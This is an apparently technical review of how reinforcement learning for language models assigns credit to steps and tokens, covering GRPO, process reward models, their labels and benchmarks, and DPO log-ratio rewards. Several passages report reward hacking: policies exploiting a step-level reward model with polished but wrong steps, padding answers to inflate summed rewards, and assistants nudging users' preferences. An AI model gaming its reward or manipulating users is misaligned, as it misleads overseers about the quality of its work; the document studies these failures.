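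A rubric divides quality into separate criteria, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* describes how trainers combine the judgments on those criteria into one number. The policy still receives an outcome reward, which doesn't show which sentence met or failed a criterion. All these reports concern models with downloadable weights, so they are weak evidence about how Anthropic, OpenAI or Google train their best models.

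### From one score to credit for each token

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If it samples six answers to the shirt problem and three are right, every token in a right answer gets +1 and every token in a wrong one gets −1. In the answer that goes wrong at "20 − 5 = 16", the tokens of the correct line "25% of 20 is 5" also get −1.

PPO can do better by using its critic. A perfect critic's estimate of the chance of success would rise from 0.8 to 0.9 over the first line and drop to 0.1 at "16". The setting $\lambda$ controls how much later changes in the estimate count towards earlier tokens. At $\lambda = 0$, the first line gets the correct total of +0.1. At the common default of 0.95, a token ten places before "16" still receives about 60% of the drop, or −0.48, which outweighs the first line's gain. PPO therefore penalises the correct first line of this short answer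 even with a perfect critic. The penalty averages out over many rollouts, because most answers with that opening succeed.

### Where a single score falls short

A reward of 1 or 0 carries at most one bit of information, whether the answer has 50 tokens or 50,000. It carries less when the result is predictable. On a problem that the policy solves once in a hundred attempts, the reward carries about 0.08 bits on average. A long rollout therefore takes a lot of computation but provides very little information about which tokens were good.

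A check on the final answer also rewards bad reasoning that reaches the correct answer. If the policy writes "20 − 5 = 15" and then "10% of 5 is 1.50, total 16.50", the solution gets full marks and the policy becomes more likely to write the false line again. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that some of their positive labels came from such solutions. They also show a case where their verifier gave a low score to a solution with a faulty explanation and a correct result. This counts as an error under the outcome label, but they consider the low score justified. A model trained on outcomes can thus sometimes learn to recognise bad reasoning, presumably because bad reasoning usually leads to wrong answers. However, the training does not reward it for doing so when the final answer is correct.

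GRPO also learns nothing from a group in which every answer gets the same reward. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports 16 rollouts per prompt. At that group size, a policy that solves a problem 95% of the time gets all 16 answers right in 44% of groups. At a 99% success rate, this rises to 85%, and a policy with a 1% success rate gets all 16 wrong just as often. Nemotron 3 Super's developers removed prompts that the model consistently answered correctly before training and ordered the rest by difficulty. This saves computation at the start, but more prompts become too easy as the policy improves.

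PPO can learn even when all the answers to a problem get the same reward. If its critic predicts a 30% chance of success and all the answers fail, the policy learns from the difference between the prediction and the reward. But if the policy never solves a problem, the critic eventually predicts zero and the signal disappears. Preference scores rarely tie exactly, so GRPO usually still gets a signal from them. When the scores are nearly equal, though, GRPO divides by a tiny standard deviation, which turns meaningless differences between them into full-sized advantages.

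### The step credit hidden in GRPO

Sullivan and Koller prove that GRPO gives different credit to different parts of an answer whenever several answers in a group begin with the same tokens, even though it copies the same number to every token of an answer.

Four of the six answers to the shirt problem begin "25% of 20 is 5" and continue "20 − 5 =". Three of these then give "15" and finish correctly, while the fourth gives "16" and fails. The other two answers begin "The net discount is 15%", which wrongly subtracts the tax from the discount, and both fail. The opening shared by the first four gets +1 three times and −1 once, an average of +0.5.

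| Stretch of text | Answers that contain it | Mean reward | Average credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "25% of 20 is 5", "20 − 5 =" | 4 | 0.75 | +0.5 |
| "15" and what follows | 3 | 1 | +1 |
| "16" and what follows | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| "The net discount is 15%" and what follows | 2 | 0 | −1 |

Together, the group's scores reward the correct opening and penalise the answer from the mistake onwards. The average reward of the answers that share an opening is a Monte Carlo estimate of that opening's prefix value, and it requires no extra sampling.

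The proof is short. Let $S$ be a set of answers that are identical up to and including token $t$. Both the token and everything before it are the same in each, so they all contribute the same gradient term $g_t$, multiplied by their own advantage $A_i$. Adding these up gives

$$\sum_{i \in S} A_i\, g_t = |S| \cdot \frac{\mathrm{mean}(r_S) - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)} \cdot g_t,$$

where $r_S$ are the rewards of the answers in $S$ and $r$ those of the whole group. This is exactly what a trainer would get by giving the shared tokens the mean reward of $S$ as a step-level reward.

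The theorem assumes that every token in the group has equal weight. The original GRPO gives less weight to tokens in long answers, but Sullivan and Koller point out that common software now uses equal weights. They also assume a single update per batch of rollouts, so the policy hasn't changed since it generated the answers and clipping has no effect.

How much step credit this provides depends on how long the answers stay identical. Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems and found that only 12 of 6,700 groups of six answers, and none of 1,100 groups of 36, lacked such structure. However, a group qualifies if just two answers share one token more than the others. A more informative result is that the shared portion grew considerably over training as the policy's answers became more alike. Two answers that differ in one early word count as sharing nothing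 after it, even if their reasoning is the same, so the hidden credit covers the beginnings of answers best. The theorem redescribes GRPO's existing gradient and adds no information to it. It weakens the claim that outcome rewards can't produce step-level credit, but the estimates behind that credit often rest on two or three answers.

Sullivan and Koller argue that the factor $|S|$ is a flaw. In the shirt example, it multiplies the +0.5 for the common opening by four. A popular opening with above-average results thus gets a large boost, so the policy explores other openings less. A popular opening with below-average results gets a large penalty, even if the best answer in the group starts with it. In one of their examples, three answers with rewards of 1, 0 and 0 share an opening, and the other three answers in the group each have a reward of 0.5. The opening's mean reward of 0.33 is below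 the group's 0.42, so training makes the start of the best answer less likely, and $|S|$ triples the penalty.

λ-GRPO corrects this by dividing each token's contribution by the number of answers that share it, so the opening counts once. (This λ is unrelated to PPO's λ setting.) The change added about ten seconds to a training run. However, common openings count for more in GRPO because the policy produces them more often, and this weighting makes the sampled gradient match the gradient of expected reward. Removing it favours exploration, but training no longer follows the expected reward exactly.

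To test the fix, Sullivan and Koller first built a small task to trigger the problem. A model chose left or right four times. One path earned a reward of 1, paths that began the same way earned a negative reward, and all others earned 0.7. λ-GRPO found and kept to the best path more often than GRPO in all six versions of the task. In the most extreme case, the model trained with λ-GRPO took that path 75% of the time by the end of training. The model trained with GRPO had come across the path early on but ended up taking it 0% of the time.

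They then trained two small language models on maths problems, each with and without a drift penalty, and tested them on five benchmarks. λ-GRPO beat GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons.

| Model and drift penalty | Before training | GRPO | λ-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, no penalty | 51.8% | 48.4% | 55.8% |
| Qwen 1.5B, with penalty | 51.8% | 53.9% | 57.4% |
| Llama 1B, no penalty | 8.1% | 8.4% | 10.0% |
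| Llama 1B, with penalty | 8.1% | 10.0% | 9.7% |

The figures are average accuracy over the five benchmarks. The largest gain, 7.4 points, is partly due to GRPO making the model worse than it was before training. The margins of error are also wide, up to nine points on one benchmark. However, λ-GRPO reached a higher peak on held-out problems in all four runs, in less than half the training steps on average. Sullivan and Koller caution that they used only small models and one training dataset, and that λ-GRPO reduces but does not remove the excessive penalty on openings that lead to good answers.

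## Step-level reward models: a score for each step of reasoning

GRPO's hidden step credit covers only the parts of an answer that other sampled answers share. A step-level reward model scores every step of an answer, including steps that no other sampled answer shares. To train one, developers have to decide where each step ends, what its label means and where the labels come from.

### What counts as a step

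Most developers split answers into steps at line breaks, which many models use unevenly. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected solutions from twelve models. Some models broke their text into many short, logically incomplete pieces, while others put several arguments in one paragraph. Zheng and colleagues removed all the line breaks and had a language model insert new ones. The language model also changed the text in fewer than 0.5% of cases, so they discarded any solution whose final answer had changed.

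A solution can be divided into steps without following the meaning of the text. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, treat any run of consecutive tokens as a step and aim for about 16 steps per solution. Many steps in an earlier dataset seemed incoherent to them, and they hypothesise that a reward model can learn without clean boundaries. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, group a fixed number of tokens and then move each boundary to the next line break.

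How an answer is divided into steps matters because each step gets one label. If a step contains three calculations and one is wrong, the label marks all three as wrong. The number of steps can also change an answer's overall score. If a reward model gives each step a 97% probability of being correct and these probabilities are multiplied, an answer in three steps scores 0.91, while the same answer in nine steps scores 0.76. When steps are separated by line breaks that the policy itself writes, the policy controls how many rewards it receives.

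### From step scores to one score

A step-level model usually makes a prediction at the last token of each step. For an answer with $K$ steps, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[z_i\log p_i + (1-z_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big],$$

where $z_i$ is the label of step $i$ and $p_i$ is the predicted probability that the step is good. The only real difference from the outcome loss is that each step has its own label. *Let's Verify Step by Step* and *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) both implement the prediction as ordinary next-token prediction. The model learns to produce a special token for its verdict, and the probability of the "no error" token is the step's score. One pass over the answer gives all the scores.

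Ranking whole answers requires a single number for each, commonly the minimum of the step scores, their product or the last score. The table shows all three for the wrong answer to the shirt problem, using invented scores for two models. One model scores each line on whether it is correct given the lines before it, and the other predicts the chance of finishing with the right price.

| Combination | Local correctness: 0.95, 0.05, 0.90 | Prefix value: 0.90, 0.10, 0.02 |
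|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Product | 0.04 | 0.002 |
| Last score | 0.90 | 0.02 |

Using the last score works for prefix values, which already take the earlier lines into account, but fails for local correctness because the last line's arithmetic is sound. Multiplying the scores works for local correctness if each score is the probability that a step is right given that the earlier ones are, since the product is then the probability that every step is right. Multiplying prefix values doesn't give that probability, and it counts the same mistake several times.

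Lightman and colleagues found little difference between using the minimum and the product of the step scores. Their step-level model picked a correct answer to 78.2% of problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) gives some support for using the last score. In its experiments, a step model's scores tracked correctness less well the further a step was from the end. Among the tree searches tested, the one that used only final scores had the best average rank.

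### Labels from people

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of step and outcome labels for language models. It used the GSM8K problems. Annotators saw a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. A step had a major mistake if it was false, or if it had to be undone to reach the right answer. The steps before it counted as correct (1), and that step and all later ones as incorrect (0). The shirt answer would get the labels 1, 0 and 0. Annotators produced 9,856 labels from 1,560 solutions.

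The study measured final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong result, and trace error, the share of correct results that the model reached with at least one wrong step. A 70-billion-parameter policy wrote 96 answers per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model selected one.

| Training of the policy | Selection by | Trace error | Final-answer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of written solutions | Majority vote | 11.4% | 22.3% |
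| Imitation | ORM | 4.4% | 14.8% |
| Imitation | Step-level model | 3.5% | 14.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 19.8% | 23.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | ORM | 12.4% | 16.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on ORM scores | ORM | 5.5% | 13.8% |
| Imitation, then ORM scores | ORM | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Imitation, then step-level scores | Step-level model | 3.8% | 12.9% |

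Training on final answers alone produced nearly as many correct answers as imitating full solutions, but the reasoning behind those answers was faulty much more often. The ORM and the step-level model performed almost equally well. The small differences in trace error mean little, because annotators often disagreed. For the step-level model in the third row, trace error is 0.5% if two annotators must confirm an error and 6.5% if one is enough.

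The ORM did so well because it had learned something close to step correctness. Its predictions after each step agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with the outcome labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step is easier than working out the answer and comparing it with the one given. They warn that this may be specific to maths, where bad reasoning seldom leads to the right result.

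Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger base model, GPT-4, harder competition problems from the MATH dataset and far more labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Labellers marked each step positive, neutral or negative, and in most of the data they stopped at the first negative step. The team mostly gave them "convincing" wrong solutions, which had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current step-level model. The model had to have scored at least one step wrongly in each of these solutions, so their labels were more useful for training it. In a smaller simulation, this selection made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

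The step-level model picked the answer it scored highest out of 1,860 for each of 500 test problems, and 78.2% of its picks were correct. The figure was 72.4% for the outcome reward model (ORM) and 69.6% for majority voting. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the ORM was trained on a different and roughly ten times larger set of solutions.

A second experiment trained three series of small reward models on identical solutions, so that only the labels differed. For the first series, a large step-level model labelled each step in place of human labellers. For the second, it gave each solution a single label, "correct" only if it accepted every step. The third series used labels from a check of the final answer. The models trained on step labels performed best at every amount of data. Those trained on the large model's whole-solution labels also outperformed those trained on the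 final-answer check, because the large model rejected solutions that reached the right answer through bad reasoning.

This is good evidence that the location of an error is useful in itself. Labeling stopped at the first mistake, so on a wrong answer the step labels added only that mistake's location to what the whole-answer labels provided. Lightman and colleagues' data also help explain why DeepMind found no clear winner. In those data, a small amount of step supervision performed about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and DeepMind had only a small amount of step supervision.

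### Labels from sampled completions

Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the annotators with a language model, called the completer. The completer continues the solution several times from the end of each step, and a program checks whether each completion reaches the right answer. A step's soft label is the share of completions that succeed, and its hard label is 1 if any of them does. Both labels estimate whether the step can still lead to the right answer, not whether the step itself is true. The team labelled about 440,000 solutions, using eight completions per step.

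The third line of the shirt answer shows the difference. Its arithmetic is correct given the price of $16, so its local correctness is 1. But completions continue from an answer that already gives $17.60, and almost none will end at $16.50, so the label is 0.

The second line, "20 − 5 = 16", causes the opposite problem. The policy recovers from it 10% of the time, and the false line gets a hard label of 1 if at least one completion succeeds. The chance of this is $1-0.9^4$, or 34%, with four completions and 57% with eight. More sampling therefore makes the hard label more likely to be wrong here, while the soft label gets closer to 0.1. On a very hard problem, the hard label can instead mark a correct step as bad. If the completer succeeds from that step only 5% of the time, eight completions all fail 66% of the time.

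Wang and colleagues saw the first of these effects when they labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With four completions from a 70-billion-parameter completer, the hard labels were 86% accurate, but their accuracy fell as the number of completions grew, while soft labels kept improving. They still trained on hard labels, which fit a standard language-model pipeline, and found no substantial difference between verifiers trained on the two kinds of label. Luo and colleagues' model, however, classified 70.1% of steps correctly after training on soft labels and 63.3% after training on hard ones.

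Each reward model chose among 256 answers from each of three large language models, and Math-Shepherd beat the ORM every time. On 500 MATH problems, it raised the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to 44.5%, compared with 40.4% with the ORM. A 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model reached 47.0% with Math-Shepherd and 45.3% with the ORM. Math-Shepherd also outperformed a reward model trained on PRM800K. Wang and colleagues attribute this to Math-Shepherd's dataset, which is four times as large, and to PRM800K's use of GPT-4 solutions, which look different from those of the models they tested.

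OmegaPRM, the method of Luo and colleagues, uses binary search to find the first error in an answer, which avoids the waste of sampling completions from every step. For a wrong answer in 16 pieces, it samples completions from the end of the eighth. If any reaches the correct answer, the error must be later; if none does, the error is probably in the first half. Four rounds are enough to locate it. The method assumes that a policy never recovers from a mistake. In the shirt problem, at least one of eight completions from the faulty line would succeed 57% of the time, sending the search past the error.

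OmegaPRM also saves the completions in a tree and searches them for errors in turn. It prefers completions with a high value of

$$Q(s,r) = \alpha^{\,1-\mathrm{MC}(s)}\,\beta^{\,\mathrm{len}(r)/L},$$

where $\mathrm{MC}(s)$ is the share of completions from prefix $s$ that succeeded and $\mathrm{len}(r)$ is the length of completion $r$. Luo and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.9$ and $L = 500$. A 500-token wrong answer scores 0.84 if it starts from a prefix that usually succeeds (0.9), and 0.48 if it starts from one that usually fails (0.1). This finds mistakes the policy should have avoided, much as Lightman and colleagues looked for convincing wrong answers.

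The paper reports that Gemini Pro's accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 51% to 69.4% with majority voting and a step-level model trained on 1.5 million of these labels. Most of the gain came from majority voting over 64 sampled answers, which reached 67.2% on its own. Weighting the votes with the step-level model added 2.2 points, compared with 0.4 points for a model trained on PRM800K and none for one trained on Math-Shepherd's data.

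### Labels from judges and planners

A language model can also judge whether a step is right. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team found that labels from completions were worse than those from a judge model or from people. Labels from completions depend as much on the model that writes the completions as on the step, since a model may reach the right answer from a false statement. The team then kept only solutions for which the judge and the completions agreed on the location of the error, which left about 40% of 860,000 samples. A model trained on these found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

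A judge's instructions set their own definition of a "good" step. The criteria in *VersaPRM* (2025), which extends step labels beyond maths, require a good step to be correct, easy to verify, appropriate and insightful. A step can count as good even if it leads in the wrong direction, provided the approach is logical. But the judge must mark a step bad if it takes extensive effort to check, even when it is true. A model trained on such labels will favour steps that are easy to follow, regardless of their prefix value.

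In some domains a program can compute the labels exactly. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, generated about a million steps from puzzles and logistics problems written in a formal planning language. A planner that is guaranteed to find the shortest plan sorts each action into one of five categories:

| Action | Reward |
|---|---|
| Impossible in the current state | 0 |
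| Makes the goal unreachable | 0.25 |
| Requires going back to an earlier state | 0.5 |
| Useful, but not part of a shortest plan | 0.75 |
| Part of a shortest plan | 1 |

The categories are free of annotation errors, but the score assigned to each one is a choice. For example, an action that makes the goal unreachable scores 0.25, although its prefix value is 0. Pisano and Navigli report that adding this data to PRM800K and Math-Shepherd substantially improved step-level models, especially outside maths.

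Pisano and Navigli also criticise the older datasets. They infer that up to a quarter of PRM800K's labels may be wrong, because its labellers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of test questions. That threshold was the minimum for admission, so it doesn't measure the actual error rate. They add that completions measure a step's usefulness instead of its correctness and leave the dataset without a gold standard.

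### Models that write a critique before the score

The models above produce a score directly, whereas a generative step-level model writes out its reasoning about a step before giving a verdict. *PRO-Step* (2026) credits GenPRM with introducing this approach and points out that the written rationale identifies the error as well as scoring the step. *PRO-Step* trains such a model for answers that draw on retrieved documents, so its critiques have to cover both whether a step follows logically and whether the retrieved passages support it.

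Writing a critique lets the model recalculate before judging. For the shirt problem, it could write "20 − 5 is 15, not 16" before giving its verdict, while a direct scorer has to detect the error in a single pass. Liu and colleagues find that generative models usually beat direct scorers built on the same base model, particularly at choosing among answers. Generative models also need fewer labels. The model in *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa et al., 2025) outperformed direct scorers trained on all of PRM800K while using 1% of its labels. However, generative models are slower because they have to generate text for every judgment.

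### Testing whether a model finds the first error

Early papers judged step-level models by how well they picked the best of many answers. A model can do well at this by recognising good final answers, even if it can't identify which step is wrong. ProcessBench tests error-finding directly, using 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from grade school to mathematical olympiads. The model must identify the earliest wrong step or indicate that there is none. The test ignores later steps because experts can reasonably disagree about whether a valid deduction from a false premise is correct.

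The score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on solutions that contain an error and its accuracy on solutions that don't. This penalises models that favour one verdict. A model that labels every solution correct has accuracies of 0% and 100%, so it scores 0. A model with accuracies of 90% and 50% scores 64%.

Locating the first error in a solution is hard even for experts who have the reference solution. Zheng and colleagues hired annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and gave each solution to three of them. If the three disagreed, up to two more joined until three gave the same answer. The team still discarded about 30% of the solutions. On the hardest set, Omni-MATH, the first three annotators agreed on only 48% of the faulty solutions that remained.

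The annotations also show that, among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% had a faulty step on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Outcome labels are a good stand-in for correct reasoning in grade-school maths, as Uesato and colleagues found, but they are less reliable on hard problems, where about half of the positive labels may go to solutions that contain a mistake.

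The step-level reward models of 2024, most of them trained on step labels estimated from completions, did poorly on ProcessBench problems harder than those in MATH. A model that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K's human labels did better, as did general language models prompted to criticise each step. Among the general models, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini beat both GPT-4o and the best open model.

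Trained step-level models have improved more slowly since then than language models in general. In a September 2026 comparison, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which the Qwen team released with its *Lessons* paper in January 2025, still had the best overall result. The paper's own method beat it by 4.2% on the MATH portion, with less step supervision. Models trained on automatically guessed step labels again scored very low.

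A reward model with a higher ProcessBench score isn't always better at choosing the best of several answers. The Qwen team's model trained on labels from completions did clearly worse on ProcessBench than the models trained on the judge's labels or the filtered set, but all three chose answers about equally well.

### Rewarding progress instead of position

A prefix value scores the whole answer so far, not the latest step's contribution. If the first line of the shirt answer has a value of 0.9, a second line that repeats it also scores 0.9. Setlur and colleagues, in *Rewarding Progress* (2024), reward the change in value instead, so the repeated line gets 0.

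The obvious way to measure this change is under the policy's own value function. But that is the policy's advantage, which the policy gradient already aims to estimate, so adding it brings no new information in principle. Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress under a different policy $\mu$, called the prover, and use the credit

$$\Psi = Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha A^{\mu}(s,a),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the prover's advantage and an action is one step. The prover need not be the stronger of the two. A prover that solves the problem from any starting point sees no change in its chances after a good or bad step, and neither does one that always fails. What matters is that its success depends on the step.

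One simple prover is the policy with several attempts. If a single completion succeeds with probability $v$, the best of $K$ succeeds with probability $1-(1-v)^K$. Suppose a step on a hard problem raises the policy's chance of success from 2% to 6%. With $K=4$, the prover's chance rises from 8% to 22%, a gain of 14 points instead of 4. On the easy shirt problem, the correct first line raises the policy's chance from 80% to 90% but the prover's by only about 0.2 points. The wrong subtraction still lowers the prover's chance by 66 points. Using this prover therefore increases the reward for rare progress on hard problems and gives little reward for routine steps on easy ones.

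The prover's advantages resemble the potential-based bonuses of Ng and colleagues, which are guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged. That guarantee doesn't apply here, because Setlur and colleagues credit each step only with the change it makes in the prover's chance of success, leaving out the changes made by later steps. The prover can therefore alter what the policy learns, which makes the method useful but also risky. Setlur and colleagues report that search was more than 8% more accurate with progress scores than with an ORM, and that reinforcement learning needed a fifth to a sixth as many samples.

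Li and colleagues measure progress without a prover or any completions. After each step $k$ they ask how probable the policy finds the known correct answer, and write the average log-probability per token as $\ell_k$. The reward is

$$\Delta_k = \max\Big(0,\ \ell_k - \max_{j<k}\ell_j\Big),$$

so a step earns something only if it makes the policy more confident in the right answer than at any earlier point. A policy can't collect the same gain twice by casting doubt on its reasoning and then restoring it. Only 4% of steps had a gain above 0.5. Li and colleagues use such differences to decide which parts of an overlong answer to penalise, and apply the step signal only when the final answer is right.

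### Training against step scores

Using a step-level model to pick among finished answers is fairly safe, since the policy doesn't adapt to it. In reinforcement learning, the policy is trained to produce whatever scores well. Training usually sums the rewards from each step to the end of the answer, so adding steps can raise the total. A correct answer with three steps scored at 0.9 each totals 2.7, while a wrong answer with eight harmless steps at 0.9 and one blunder at 0.05 totals 7.25.

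Cheng and colleagues, in *Stop Summation* (2025), replace the sum with the minimum, in a method called PURE. The correct answer then gets 0.9 and the wrong one 0.05, and extra steps can't raise either. To use an ordinary trainer, PURE rescales the step rewards as

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i,$$

where a small $T$ gives nearly all the weight to the lowest score. With $T = 0.1$, the scores 0.95, 0.05 and 0.60 become about 0.0001, 0.050 and 0.002, which add up to roughly the minimum. In their experiments, training with the sum collapsed almost at once. With the minimum, step scores alone matched training on checked answers in about 30% as many steps. Adding checked answers for a tenth of the problems reduced exploitation further and gave their best model, which averaged 53.3% over five maths benchmarks.

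The minimum removes the incentive to pad, but a policy can still write steps that the reward model wrongly approves. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) therefore uses step scores only when every answer in a group is wrong, since the policy would learn nothing from GRPO in that case. Groups with both right and wrong answers are trained with plain GRPO, and groups in which every answer is right get no step scores. All-wrong groups are common, at least before training, when a 1.5-billion-parameter policy failed every attempt on 46% of MATH problems.

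In those groups, each token in step $j$ of answer $i$ receives

$$A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j}-\bar c}{\sigma(c)}, \qquad c_{i,j} = \sum_{k\ge j} r_{i,k},$$

where $\bar c$ and $\sigma(c)$ are the mean and standard deviation of all such sums in the group. The table gives the average accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model over six maths benchmarks.

| Training method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
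| GRPO | 24.8% |
| Dr. GRPO | 26.6% |
| Product of step scores as the only reward | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, with the gate | 26.7% |
| VeriGate without the gate | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Agrawal and colleagues report an improvement over GRPO of about 20%, and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter model. Those figures average the relative gains on each benchmark. In percentage points, the gains are 3.0 and 1.6, and more than two-thirds of the 3.0-point gain comes from one benchmark, AMC. The gate seems to matter most, since adding it to the crude product raises accuracy from 10.0% to 26.7%. VeriGate's more careful step credit adds about one point. Dr. GRPO, which has no step-level model, does nearly as well as the gated product.

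The same paper shows a policy exploiting its reward model. On hard problems, a policy trained on the product of one step-level model's scores averaged 0.51 from that model but 0.03 from Math-Shepherd, a step-level model it hadn't trained against. VeriGate's policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14 from the same two models. Both policies solved fewer than 2% of the problems. The first had learned to write solutions that its own reward model scored highly, often with tidy, numbered steps that contained a basic error.

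Agrawal and colleagues prove that their credit doesn't change if the policy adopts a style that shifts or scales all of a group's summed scores equally. The proof doesn't cover a style that appears in only some answers. Because $c_{i,j}$ is a sum, padding an answer with extra steps still raises its credit. For example, if two wrong answers have three and six steps, and every step scores 0.8, the opening step gets a credit of 0 in the shorter answer and +1.8 in the longer one. The gate confines this problem to groups with no right answer.

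A fixed step-level model also becomes outdated as the policy improves. Before Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with Math-Shepherd's scores, using those scores to select among the model's answers gave a correct one for 37.3% of MATH problems, against 35.1% for a simple majority vote. After training, selecting by score gave 41.1%, against 42.3% for the majority vote.

### DeepSeek-R1's objections and the replies

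In the 2025 report on R1, DeepSeek's researchers listed step-level reward models among their unsuccessful attempts, for three reasons. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to decide whether an intermediate step is correct, and they found automatic labels unsatisfactory and human labels impossible to scale. Third, the model being trained can exploit a learned reward model, and retraining the reward model to keep up takes extra resources and complicates the system. They accepted that step-level models are good at ranking answers and guiding search, but judged the benefit too small to justify the added computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

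The objection that steps are hard to define is somewhat weaker now, because OmegaPRM and Li and colleagues get usable signals after splitting the reasoning at nearly arbitrary points. Such splits work best for signals based on prefix value or progress, which can be defined after any token. Judging local correctness still requires a complete thought. Filtering by agreement and using exact planners have improved label quality, but the planners cover only problems that can be stated formally.

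The strongest objection to step-level reward models is still that they can be exploited. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a learned judge of steps brings back the weakness that rule-based answer checks had removed, and proposes checking steps by program instead. PURE and VeriGate don't refute this, since both get their best results by keeping a rule-based check of the final answer, and in VeriGate that check overrules the step-level model whenever the two could conflict. Liu and colleagues similarly conclude from their survey of the field that step-level models often beat outcome models at selecting answers and guiding search, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear.

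### The case for overseeing the reasoning

Some researchers want step scores even where they don't raise accuracy, because step scores reward reasoning that people endorse. Outcome rewards go to any method that produces a good result, including one that nobody understands or would accept. Lightman and colleagues call step scores inherently safer, and stress that step scores also gave better results in their experiments, so developers didn't have to trade performance for safety.

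Uesato and colleagues also argue that judging each action can keep training from reinforcing tampering. An assistant rewarded for users' overall satisfaction could raise its reward by nudging users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action when it happens, a later change in their preferences doesn't affect the reward for the action that caused it, so training doesn't reinforce the manipulation. The judges must understand each action well enough to evaluate it without seeing its results. In chip design, for instance, assessing each design decision takes deep expertise, while measuring power consumption is easy.

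The argument also depends on the written steps reflecting how the model reaches its answer. Uesato and colleagues caution that most of the reasoning may happen inside the network and never appear in the text. If so, rewarding the written steps may teach a model to write steps that score well without changing how it reaches its answers.

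## Token-level rewards computed from probability ratios

A log-ratio reward scores every token without step labels. It compares the token's probability under a language model trained on judgments of whole answers with its probability under the reference model. The score is positive if training made the token more likely and negative if training made it less likely.

### From preferences to a probability ratio

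The formula comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a 2023 method that trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. DPO starts from the usual goal of training on human preferences, which is a high score $r(x,y)$ with little drift from the reference model. A coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of drift. The policy that best meets this goal has an exact formula:

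$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

It takes the reference model's probability for each answer and raises or lowers it according to the score. The number $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the score gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

All answers to a prompt share the same $Z(x)$, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one score from another. DPO therefore puts the log-ratio where the score used to be, and trains the policy directly on the comparisons:

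$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training triples the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one. The chosen answer then scores $0.1 \times \log 6$, or 0.18 points, higher than the rejected one, which corresponds to a 54% chance that a person prefers it.

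The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the log-ratio of the answer is a sum with one term per token:

$$r_t = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}$$

This split is only arithmetic. It doesn't establish that $r_t$ measures what a token contributed. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, supplied an interpretation. They give each token its own true reward $r(s_t,a_t)$, and write $V^*(s)$ for the reward, less the cost of drift, that the best policy can expect from prefix $s$. Two facts about that policy are enough. It chooses tokens with probability $e^{(Q^*-V^*)/\beta}$, and $Q^*$ is the token's reward plus $\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ plus the value of the next prefix. Substituting the second into the first gives

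$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t).$$

If the true reward arrives only at the end of the answer, the log-ratio of an earlier token is the change in value that the token causes. In the shirt problem, "16" should then get a large negative score and the correct first line a small positive one. The right-hand side is also the true reward plus a potential-based bonus. Ng and colleagues proved that such bonuses don't change the best policy, so the log-ratios and the true rewards have the same best policy.

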